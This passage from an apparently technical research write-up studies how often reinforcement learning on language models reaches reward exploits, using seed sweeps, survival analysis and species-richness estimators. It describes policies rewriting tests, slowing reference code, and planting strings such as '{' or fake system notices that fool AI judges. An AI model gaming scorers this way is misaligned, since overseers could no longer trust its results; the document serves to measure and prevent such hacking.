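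Because exploits can chain flaws together, flaws and routes must be counted separately. If any of three entry flaws can lead to either of two scoring flaws, there are five flaws but six routes. Repairing the two scoring flaws closes all six routes. Training could therefore reach many routes in an environment that a few repairs would make safe.

Counts from different catalogues are also hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tried to map the findings of BenchJack, an automated auditor with eight classes of vulnerability, onto their own seven classes. A BenchJack finding that the agent and the evaluator share a machine could correspond to any of five classes, or to none if the sharing gave no route to the reward. Using their own scheme, the annotators could not classify the condition that made the exploit possible in 43% of cases. About a fifth of the notes on these cases described the evaluator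 opening the agent's file in a way that let the file run code.

Both catalogues draw on observations of finished agents, not of training runs. An agent may have learned its exploits in other environments or worked them out during the task, and the BenchShield collection includes cases in which someone prompted the agent to look for exploits. The catalogues help with writing detectors because they show that certain exploits exist and that current models can carry them out, but measuring how often reinforcement learning in those environments would reach each exploit requires a seed sweep.

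### Estimating how many exploits remain unseen

A sweep of training runs will usually miss some exploits. Ecologists surveying insects in a forest similarly want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. It treats each input as an insect and the behaviour the input triggers as its species. For reward exploits, we can treat each exploiting run as an insect and its type of exploit as the species.

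The methods rely on the rarest types observed. Common types are little help in estimating what is missing, because almost any sample would include them. A type that appeared only once could easily have been missed, so finding many such types suggests that the sample missed others.

Suppose 40 exploiting runs, each showing one type, reveal 12 types. Five types appear once, two appear twice, and the other five account for the remaining 31 runs. Let $n$ be the number of runs, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the numbers of types seen once and twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next exploiting run shows a new type is

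$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{5}{40} = 12.5\%.$$

This is because, if we set aside each of the 40 runs in turn, exactly five have a type that does not appear among the other 39.

The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound on the total number of types, where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number observed:

$$\hat S = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 12 + \frac{25}{4} = 18.25.$$

(Böhme's full formula multiplies the second term by $(n-1)/n$, which gives 18.09.) The bound follows from a short argument. If type $i$ appears $\lambda_i$ times on average in a sweep of this size, and its count follows a Poisson distribution, the expected numbers of types seen zero, one and two times are

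$$F_0 = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad F_1 = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad F_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $F_1^2 \le 2F_0F_2$, so the number of unseen types is at least $F_1^2/(2F_2)$. This bound is close to the actual number when the rare types are about equally likely. Otherwise, there may be many more unseen types than the bound.

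In the example, the two estimates together suggest about six unseen types with a combined 12.5% chance of appearing, or around 2% each. This is similar to the environment at the start of this section, which has many exploits that are each hard to reach.

Böhme's results show how well this can work with far more data. After 12 hours of fuzzing an image library, his fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 execution paths, of which 447 had appeared once and 70 twice. From these counts, Chao1 estimates a total of about 6,370 paths. With the 24-hour data, it estimates about 5,200. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and was finding very few new ones. The 24-hour estimate was therefore slightly too low, and the 12-hour estimate was too high, even though Chao1 is meant to give a lower bound.

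Forty runs are a tiny sample by comparison. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is below $1/n$. With 40 runs, the typical error could still be as large as 16 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. Chao1 also depends heavily on how the experimenter distinguishes types. If two of the types seen once need the same fix, merging them leaves 11 types, with three seen once and three seen twice, and the estimate falls from 18.25 to 12.5. If one of the types seen twice was instead two different exploits, there are 13 types, with seen-once types numbering seven and one type seen twice, and the estimate rises to 37.5.

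Working with degrees of similarity is a partial remedy. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, extends the method to estimate how likely a new observation is to resemble values seen a given number of times. The worst-case error is of the same order as for exact matches. An experimenter still has to define what counts as similar, and the method doesn't estimate the total number of types.

### Where training runs break the assumptions

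Both estimators assume that each observation is an independent draw and that the probability of each type stays fixed. Individual rollouts violate these assumptions because once an exploit dominates a run, that run can produce thousands of nearly identical examples. If the experimenter counted rollouts, $n$ would be enormous and $f_1$ perhaps zero, and the Good–Turing estimate would suggest that nothing remained to be found. The run should therefore be the unit of observation.

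Runs can also depend on each other. Forty runs from one starting model inherit the same propensities, so an exploit that this model almost never samples will be missing from all of them. The seeds give independent information about training from that model, but together they count as one observation about starting models. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, 33 of the main runs shared only three starting policies. An estimate of unseen exploit types from such runs applies only to those policies, and a broader estimate needs more starting models as well as more seeds.

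Probabilities can also change abruptly. Böhme found that the number of paths sometimes seemed to level off and then jumped, for example when the fuzzer happened to produce a code that a program requires at the start of a file. Similarly, if a policy learned to edit files halfway through training, this might make a new group of exploits possible. No estimator can predict such a group from runs that ended before the policy learned to edit files.

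Perhaps the most serious problem is that a successful exploit can hide others. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, ten patterns on hard problems did not reach onset, although each had at least as much exposure as the least exposed pattern that did. Nine of the ten were in runs where a pattern with higher exposure took over. A catalogue of only the successful exploits would miss these, even though training might well have reached them without the competition.

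Recording every exploit that appears in a run, including those that never take over, recovers some of this. Böhme describes a version of the estimators for observations that can belong to several species. Chao2 uses the same formula as Chao1, but $f_1$ and $f_2$ count the types that appeared in exactly one run and exactly two runs. The discovery estimate divides $f_1$ by the total number of sightings. If the 40 runs produced 56 sightings and five types had still appeared in only one run each, the chance that the next sighting is of a new type would be about $5/56 \approx 9\%$.

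An experimenter could test all this in an environment with planted exploits. EleutherAI knows that djinn contains 26 planted types, so the experimenter could estimate the total from a small sweep and see how far the estimate falls short of 26.

### Blocking each exploit and training again

The most direct way to find hidden exploits is to block the known ones and run training again. Lyu and colleagues did this in four runs, blocking single patterns.

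Zhong and colleagues automated a similar process for benchmarks, without training the attacker. One AI agent tries to pass the tests without doing the task, a second repairs the tests, and a third checks that an honest solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. For one task in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics processors, an attacker found that it could make its program look faster by slowing down the reference program. Attackers that could read the test code used this exploit twice, while agents that couldn't read it never found the exploit in 49 attempts. An experimenter should list exploits found this way separately, because their existence doesn't show that a policy in training would reach them.

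Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with known loopholes, and used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to get the best outcome it could. After each iteration, they wrote a patch for every successful loophole and added it to the prompt, and strategies that violated a patch received no reward. On the 32 systems based on real regulations, training found 61% of the known loopholes, compared with 54% when they sampled the untrained model the same number of times without patches.

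That procedure is good for building a catalogue but less suitable for measuring reach rates. The patches were part of the prompt, which gave the policy information about what had already worked, and the policy kept its training from earlier iterations. For measuring reach, it would be better to make the repairs in the scorer, leave the prompt unchanged and restart each round from the original model with new seeds. The first round then gives reach rates for the original environment, and later rounds show what would remain after the repairs.

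The Good–Turing estimate can be used to predict the share of second-round runs that will still reach an exploit. Suppose that 95% of first-round runs exploited something, and that each exploit has its own constant hazard rate, unaffected by the others. The total hazard over a run is then $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. If unseen types account for 12.5% of it, blocking all 12 known types leaves a hazard of about 0.375, and $1 - e^{-0.375} \approx 31\%$ of new runs should still reach an exploit. A much higher share would suggest that the known exploits had been hiding others, or that the repairs had introduced new ones.

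## Running many seeds and estimating how often exploits appear

To check a prediction such as that 31%, an experimenter has to repeat one training recipe many times and count the runs that reach a reward exploit. The count depends on what the experimenter varies between repeats.

### What a seed can change

Random numbers in training set the initial weights of a network trained from scratch, the order of the prompts, and the tokens the policy samples in each rollout. If fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, they also affect the fine-tuned checkpoint. A sweep can vary any of these and hold the others fixed.

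| What differs between runs | What the reach rate then measures |
|---|---|
| Rollout sampling | How often this model, trained on these prompts in this order, comes across the exploit and amplifies it |
| Data order | How often the exploit appears when the order of the prompts is arbitrary |
| Fine-tuned starting checkpoint | How often the whole recipe, including the fine-tuning, leads to the exploit |
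| Initial weights | How often the architecture and training data lead to the exploit, whatever the starting weights |

When only the rollout sampling varies between runs, differences in whether and when they discover an exploit come from luck in sampling. Deng and colleagues, for example, treat the prompt order as part of the recipe, so repeats of one recipe share the same order, but their repeats still reached onset at different steps. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from a single set of pretrained weights, which is the same for every seed, so the reach rate applies only to that model.

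Researchers sometimes also change the experimental conditions deliberately from seed to seed. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the seed fixed the order of the fine-tuning data and the sampling of rollouts, but it also determined which exploit strings the researchers planted at which dose. On hard problems, the policy exploited one of the judges under one seed out of three. This is not a reach rate of 33%, because only that seed's doses gave any string a high exposure to that judge.

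It is safer to give each source of randomness its own seed and run every combination. Five prompt orders and five sampling seeds make 25 runs. If runs with the same prompt order mostly agree and runs with different orders don't, the order matters more than the sampling.

### How far repeated runs can diverge

In *Steering RL Training*, every run without a countermeasure learned to exploit. Other runs used monitors to flag suspected exploits, and either penalized the flagged rollouts or screened them out of the update. In most of these runs, the exploit either stayed almost absent or spread to 40% to 60% of answers. With penalties from a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the average exploit rate over three runs was 15%, but only one of the three had learned to exploit. An experimenter who trained only once would have concluded that the penalty either worked or failed badly.

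Three runs per setup are also too few for comparing countermeasures. The exploit rate rose above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs (three seeds for each of five monitors). If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. The project's significance tests average over the three seeds and compare the results problem by problem, so they can show whether those particular models differ, but not whether three new seeds would give the same result.

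Studies of how models acquire capabilities have used many more seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one of runs that did well and one of runs that failed. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

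Zhao and colleagues also trained 80 copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with a new, random final attention layer and output layer, on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of copies stayed near 0% accuracy because they did not learn the answer format, while another reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher.

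Another of their experiments more closely resembles the choice between an exploit and an honest solution. Networks learned to turn English statements into questions, using training examples that two rules fit perfectly. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Only a separate test could distinguish which rule a network had learned. Of 80 six-layer networks, most followed the correct rule throughout the test, while some followed the wrong one throughout.

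When outcomes divide like this, the average combines the share of runs that succeed with how well those runs do. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over a range of network widths because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving. The average exploit rate could similarly fall because fewer runs exploit, even if those runs exploit more. A sweep should therefore report the reach rate separately from the exploit rate among runs that reached onset.

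Seeds also differ in when they learn an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to complete a repeated sequence of numbers. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The ability appeared abruptly, when several attention heads (parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use) learned the relevant patterns. Copying these patterns into the preceding checkpoint recovered most of the ability.

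Baherwani and colleagues used a binary search over checkpoints up to 1,000 steps apart to find the first one with the ability, and dated onset to the midpoint between it and the previous checkpoint. The search works only if the model never loses the ability once it has it, which they confirmed for their tasks. It could misdate an exploit that fades and returns, as in Wu and Tang's runs.

Both studies concern capabilities learned by predicting text rather than exploits learned from rewards. Their runs also started from different random weights, a source of variation that most reinforcement learning sweeps lack. The studies show that one run can be a very misleading sample of what a training recipe produces, but they can't be used to estimate how often training reaches exploits.

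### Survival curves and censored runs

The reach rate doesn't reflect timing, so a run with onset at step 60 counts the same as one with onset at step 290. Survival analysis, which medical researchers apply to the time until a patient dies or relapses, uses the timing and can handle runs of different lengths.

Let $T$ be the step at which a run has its onset. The *survival curve* $S(t)$ is the probability that a run gets past step $t$ without onset, and the *hazard rate* $h(t)$ is the probability of onset at step $t$ for a run that has not had one before:

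$$S(t) = \Pr(T > t), \qquad h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t).$$

A run gets past step $t$ only if it avoids onset at every step through $t$, so $S(t)$ is the product of $1 - h(u)$ over all steps $u \le t$. The reach rate for a budget of $B$ steps is $1 - S(B)$.

A run that ends without onset is *censored*. If it ended at step 300, we know only that $T > 300$. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses such a run for as long as it lasted:

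$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here the $t_i$ are the steps at which onsets occurred, $d_i$ is the number of runs with onset at $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of runs still going without onset just before $t_i$.

In a hypothetical sweep of ten runs, each limited to 300 steps, exploits first appear in four runs, at steps 60, 90, 120 and 150. The other six finish without one.

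| Onset step | Runs still without onset | Factor | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 90 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 120 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
| 150 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.6 |

The estimated reach rate is 40%, the same as the plain count, because every run without onset lasted the full 300 steps. If two of those six had crashed at step 100, six runs would remain before the onset at step 120 and five before the one at step 150. Survival would fall to $0.8 \times 5/6 \times 4/5 \approx 0.53$, for an estimated reach rate of 47%. Counting the crashed runs as failures to reach the exploit gives 40%, which is too low, while discarding them gives 50% and ignores the 100 steps each completed without onset.

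The estimator assumes that censoring is unrelated to how close a run was to onset. Random hardware failures meet this condition. If the experimenter stops runs whose exploit rate has started to rise, the sweep loses the runs that were about to reach onset, and the estimate is too low.

### The constant hazard and the misleading mean

If the hazard is the same at every step and in every run, the best estimate is the number of onsets divided by the number of steps at which an onset could have happened. In the invented sweep, this is

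$$\hat h = \frac{4}{60 + 90 + 120 + 150 + 6 \times 300} = \frac{4}{2{,}220} \approx 0.18\% \text{ per step}.$$

A constant hazard of this size implies a reach rate of $1 - (1 - 0.0018)^{300} \approx 42\%$, close to the observed 40%. It also implies an average wait of $1/\hat h = 555$ steps.

The four observed onsets have a mean of 105 steps, but this leaves out the slow runs. Entering the six censored runs as 300 gives a mean of 222, which depends on when the experimenter stopped. If those runs had continued to step 600 without onset, the mean would have been 402. The median is more robust. Deng and colleagues enter runs without onset at the final step, which does not distort the median as long as more than half of the runs reach onset. Fewer than half do in the invented sweep, so we can say only that the median seems to lie beyond step 300.

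### When exploits compete

When one exploit can hide another, each needs its own hazard rate. Suppose the runs in the invented sweep with onsets at steps 60 and 120 rewrote the tests, while those with onsets at steps 90 and 150 changed the target number. Each exploit then took over in 20% of runs.

To estimate the hazard of changing the target, we can treat a run as censored when test rewriting takes over. The survival factors are then 8/9 at step 90 and 6/7 at step 150, which multiply to 0.76. An estimated 24% of runs would therefore change the target within 300 steps if rewriting the tests were impossible. The same calculation for rewriting the tests gives 21%. The two figures add up to more than 40% because each assumes the other exploit is impossible.

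Those estimates assume that runs in which one exploit took over were otherwise as likely as the rest to find the other. This is doubtful, because a policy that has learned to edit files is probably closer to finding both exploits. Lyu and colleagues censor competing exploits in this way when fitting a Cox model, which relates the hazard to measured properties such as exposure. The direct check is to block one exploit and train again. The 20% figures are the right ones for describing what happened in the original environment.

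### What the shape of the hazard suggests

If the hazard is constant, earlier training has not made the policy more or less likely to reach the exploit. We would expect this if onset depends on a rare lucky sample that the update then quickly amplifies. The standard deviation of onset times would be about as large as their mean.

A rising hazard suggests that progress towards the exploit accumulates. With the judge that Lyu and colleagues built to accept every unboxed answer, onset came after about 300 accepted samples. If onset required exactly 300 accepted samples, and these arrived independently at an average of three per step, it would come at around step 100 with a standard deviation of six steps. Random variation almost averages out over so many samples, so all the seeds would have similar onsets. The runs in *Steering RL Training* are closer to this pattern. Their onsets came between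 about steps 80 and 100, whereas a constant hazard with a mean of 90 steps would put only 8% of onsets in that range.

The onset threshold can also produce a rising hazard. If onset is defined as exploits appearing in half of all rollouts, it can't happen until the exploit has had time to spread, even if discovery was equally likely at every step. Recording both the step of the first rewarded exploit and the step of onset separates the time to discovery from the time the exploit takes to spread.

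A falling hazard suggests that an exploit not found early becomes harder to find. The policy may settle into honest solutions and stop sampling alternatives. With GRPO, an exploit also gets a smaller advantage as more of the other rollouts in its group earn the reward. Or the learning rate may decrease over the run, as it does in many recipes.

The average hazard across a sweep can fall even if each run's hazard is constant. Suppose half of the seeds have a hazard of 1% per step and the other half can never reach the exploit. The average hazard starts at 0.5%. After 100 steps, 37% of the susceptible runs have not reached the exploit. They make up only 27% of all the runs still without it, so the average hazard is 0.27%. After 300 steps, it is 0.05%, because almost all the remaining runs are ones that can never reach the exploit.

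This holds generally. Suppose each run has its own constant hazard $h$, and treat time as continuous. A run without onset by time $t$ has then survived with probability $e^{-ht}$, so the average hazard among the remaining runs is

$$\bar h(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h e^{-ht}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-ht}]}, \qquad \frac{d\bar h}{dt} = -\operatorname{Var}(h \mid T > t).$$

The average therefore falls whenever the remaining runs differ in their hazards, and it falls faster the more they differ.

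To find out whether starting checkpoints cause such a decline, the experimenter can retrain from the same checkpoints with new sampling seeds. If the same checkpoints lead to early onsets again, the checkpoints differ in their hazards. If the new onset times are unrelated to the old ones, the first results came from sampling luck or changes during training.

The invented sweep is consistent with either a falling or a constant hazard. All four onsets come in the first half, which might suggest a falling hazard, but at a constant 0.18% per step, six runs would all get through the last 150 steps without onset about one time in five. The difference matters a great deal for longer training. With a constant hazard, more than 99% of runs would reach the exploit within 3,000 steps, whereas if the six remaining runs can never reach it, the share stays at 40%.

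### How many runs are enough

If the reach rate is $r$, the chance that none of $n$ independent runs reaches the exploit is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest reach rate that a sweep without onsets leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The same reasoning gives a lower limit when every run reaches the exploit.

| Number of runs | Upper limit if none reach onset | Lower limit if all reach onset |
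|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

The middle column also gives the lowest reach rate at which an exploit has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sweep of each size. A reach rate of 1% requires 299 runs, since the chance that the exploit appears in none of them, $0.99^{299}$, is just below 5%. A run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four GPUs, so 299 runs would take nearly 3,600 GPU-hours.

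Intermediate results are even less precise. Four onsets in ten runs are compatible with a reach rate from 12% to 74%. With 50 onsets in 100 runs, the range is 40% to 60%.

Putting an upper limit on the starting propensity takes far less compute than putting one on the reach rate. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples from each starting policy on each set of problems, about 5% of the number of rollouts in one of their training runs. By the same formula, a string that never appears among those samples has a propensity below 0.075%. But this doesn't limit the reach rate, because training can raise the propensity.

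Longer runs can substitute for more runs only if the hazard is constant and the same for all seeds. In that case, 100 runs of 300 steps without onset give the same upper bound on the hazard as ten runs of 3,000 steps without onset, about 0.01% per step. If some seeds are susceptible and others aren't, ten long runs still sample only ten seeds.

Comparing two recipes takes more runs than measuring one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that an experimenter needs about 16 seeds per recipe to defend a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. These figures match the standard formula

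$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$, the standard deviation between runs, is 5 points. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Reach rates need much larger samples because each run counts only as 0 or 1. Near a reach rate of 50%, the standard deviation is about 50 points instead of 5. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% takes about 90 runs per recipe, and detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes nearly 1,600. A sweep of ordinary size can therefore show that a recipe change nearly eliminates an exploit, but not that it makes the exploit slightly rarer.

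### Runs that share a starting checkpoint

All these calculations assume independent runs, but runs from one checkpoint inherit the same propensities, so their outcomes tend to agree. Suppose a sweep has $n$ runs in total, with $m$ from each checkpoint, and the outcomes of two runs from the same checkpoint have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the estimated reach rate is then

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right].$$

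The extra term appears because each run shares part of its variation with $m-1$ others, so the sweep is only as precise as one with $n/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent runs.

Lyu and colleagues started 11 main runs from each of three checkpoints. In a sweep of 33 repeats with that layout, a correlation of 0.1 would leave the equivalent of 16.5 independent runs, and a correlation of 0.5 would leave 5.5. If the checkpoint completely determined the outcome, there would be only three. (Their own runs also differed in the judge and the difficulty of the problems, so they were not simple repeats.)

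Counting by checkpoint instead of by run can weaken a result. Lyu and colleagues compared exposure with the judge's acceptance rate as predictors of which exploit takes over first. In the 18 runs with exploitation, exposure did better in ten and never did worse, which gives a p-value of 0.002. Those runs came from only nine checkpoints. When the comparison was counted by checkpoint, exposure did better in seven and never did worse, and the p-value rose to 0.016.

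For a fixed number of runs, using a new checkpoint each time gives the most precise estimate of a recipe's overall reach rate, but estimating $\rho$ still requires a few repeats per checkpoint. Producing new checkpoints can take little compute. In their smaller follow-up experiment, Lyu and colleagues produced ten checkpoints and trained from six of them in about 14 GPU-hours, of which the six training runs took about 12.

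The number of distinct checkpoints matters most when no run in a sweep develops the exploit. If 100 runs from 100 checkpoints show no onset, the reach rate is probably below 3%. If the 100 runs came from only five checkpoints, and the checkpoint determines whether a run exploits, as many as 45% of checkpoints could still lead to the exploit.

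## Testing which exploit a run finds first

A seed sweep shows how often each exploit takes over, but not why a run finds one exploit before another. To learn why, an experimenter has to change one suspected cause while holding the others fixed. Lyu and colleagues did this for two causes: how often the policy produces an exploit, and how often the scorer rewards it.

An unexpected result in earlier work on AI judges that grade mathematics answers motivated the study. One such judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted many meaningless strings in tests, which suggested that a policy trained against it would learn to exploit it, but the policy didn't. A policy did exploit R1-Distill-Verifier, a more accurate judge made by fine-tuning the same model.

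### Fourteen strings at three doses

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were math problems with whole-number answers. The 14 families of exploit strings included single symbols such as "{", single words such as "True", opening phrases such as "Thought process:", fake system notices, and a claim that the model's "advanced algorithms" had found the answer to be correct.

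Lyu and colleagues fixed one string per family and submitted it to each judge as the answer to 471 problems. A string's *acceptance rate* is the share of problems on which the judge accepted it. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it came from accepted it on only 13%. A much larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" on 85% but accepted almost none of the other strings.

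To control how often the policy produced each string, they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with strings in place of some of them. They split the families at random into three groups and rotated the groups through three doses:

| Group | One of its strings | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 families) | "Advanced algorithms" claim | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| B (5 families) | "Thought process:" | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
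| C (4 families) | "True" | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The percentages are shares of the 2,000 examples for each string. In this arrangement, called a Latin square, every string gets every dose once, so the strings a judge accepts most often can't always be the ones the policy has seen most. The judge's acceptance rates don't change between seeds, so if a different string is found first, the cause must be the doses or chance.

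The exposure of a string, in expected rewarded exploits per training step, is

$$x = N\,\hat p\,a,$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat p$ the propensity measured on the fine-tuned policy before reinforcement learning, and $a$ the acceptance rate. One starting policy wrote the "advanced algorithms" claim in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. With 256 rollouts per step, its exposure was $256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.33$.

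Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs and recorded the exposures before each one. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, three seeds, and two difficulty levels. Problems counted as hard if the original policy had solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved them five to seven times. Nine more runs used hard problems and three judges held back to test whether the findings would transfer. The last three runs were controls without planted strings.

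### The order and timing of onsets

At least one string reached onset in 12 of the 36 runs. The first string to do so had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six, and the highest propensity in two. In five of those runs, it had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity, but had the highest product of the two.

The runs also reproduced the puzzle from the earlier work. Within each seed, all the judges faced the same starting policy. On hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier under all three seeds. It exploited the model that R1-Distill-Verifier came from under only one seed, the one in which a string's exposure to that judge was high enough. Yet R1-Distill-Verifier judged the policy's ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%).

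Exposure has a smaller advantage over acceptance rate in predicting which strings reach onset at all. In the runs with the four main judges, a string that reached onset has higher exposure than one that didn't 97.4% of the time, and a higher acceptance rate 93.7% of the time. Someone who only wants a list of dangerous strings could do fairly well by testing how often the judge accepts each one.

Lyu and colleagues also fitted a survival model to the first onsets. The hazard rate rose by a factor of 10.5 (95% interval 5.1 to 58.8) for each unit of the natural logarithm of exposure. This means that doubling a string's exposure multiplied its hazard by about five (95% interval about three to 17). The interval is wide because the estimate rests on 12 onsets.

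The onset step fell roughly as one over exposure. The fitted relation was

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03\log x, \qquad\text{or}\qquad t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}.$$

We would expect this if a string needed a fixed number of rewards to reach onset and collected them at a steady rate. Neither condition held exactly, since the winning strings collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, and the rate rose as training reinforced them. The lowest exposure that led to an onset in the main runs was 1.92, but those runs lasted only 300 steps, and lower exposures might lead to an onset in longer runs.

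The relation probably doesn't hold for much more common exploits. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes runs in which a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. "Copper" appeared in 0.31% of the stories before training and took 45 steps to reach half of them. "Forgotten" started at 7.81%, about 25 times as high, and took 11 steps. If the time were inversely proportional to the starting rate, "forgotten" would have needed fewer than two steps. However quickly the policy finds an exploit, the exploit takes time to spread from a few percent of rollouts to half of them. Lyu and colleagues' study used a threshold of 5 percentage points, which leaves out most of that growth.

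The rarest word, "Tuesday", appeared in 0.16% of stories at the start and 47.7% after 100 steps. Prime Intellect concluded that no level of rarity is safe. But at 128 rollouts per step, a word with that starting frequency turns up about once every five steps. Even combined, the exploit strings in Lyu and colleagues' original policy were more than ten times rarer, so the "Tuesday" run provides little evidence about very rare exploits.

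### Why nothing happened on easy problems

No string reached onset on easy problems, even though some had exposures as high as 9.4. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened ($p = 0.016$). Exposure is therefore not enough to predict onset across tasks. Deng and colleagues also found, in their coding environment, that the initial rate of hacking doesn't by itself determine onset.

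GRPO's advantage formula may explain this, because it gives an accepted rollout a smaller advantage when the judge accepts a larger share of its group. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of rollouts on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only about 0.7 on easy ones.

A smaller push might only delay the onset. The effect is stronger once we include the times when the judge rejects the string. For large groups, an accepted rollout has an advantage of $(1-q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and a rejected one $-q/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. If the judge accepts the string with probability $a$, its average advantage is

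$$\frac{a(1-q) - (1-a)q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

For the "advanced algorithms" claim, with $a = 0.61$, this is about $+0.98$ on hard problems, where $q = 0.21$, and about $-0.06$ on easy ones, where $q = 0.64$. The exploit works 61% of the time, which is more often than honest attempts succeed on hard problems but slightly less often than they succeed on easy ones. Training should therefore slowly remove it on easy problems.

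Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity as an alternative to exposure. This raised the 97.4% figure above to 99.3%, mostly by lowering the scores of strings on easy problems. This was a secondary analysis. The hard and easy problems also came from the two source datasets in different proportions, so difficulty may not fully explain the improvement.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that a similar comparison mattered in a small transformer trained on 64 multiplication problems. The scorer accepted one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate stayed the same while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. The network uses the same weights for all the problems, so training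 on the other 63 made an answer that was rewarded on only one problem less likely. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the figure rose to 16% on average, though one seed out of ten, at 56%, accounts for the rise.

An experimenter should therefore measure how often the scorer accepts a particular exploit across many prompts, as Lyu and colleagues did, and not just its overall error rate. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) drew on 58 studies of faulty scorers and similarly concluded that the outcome of training depends more on whether the policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs.

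Exposure can also fail to predict which exploits spread alongside good work. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a scorer that accepted any answer containing a chosen word or phrase, so the acceptance rate for those answers was always 100%. Rare phrases still became common when they tended to appear in correct answers, because training reinforced those answers and the phrases along with them. They faded when they tended to appear in wrong answers, so two phrases with the same exposure could end up at very different frequencies.

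### Predictions made before training

In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were exploit strings, and up to 14 strings competed at once. Lyu and colleagues then ran a cleaner test with only two planted strings, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one string had the higher propensity and the other the higher acceptance rate, and recorded which string they expected to win. Each pair had two seeds. These are the figures for seed 0:

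| Judge | Planted string | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Advanced algorithms" claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| | Promise of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Promise of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
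| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

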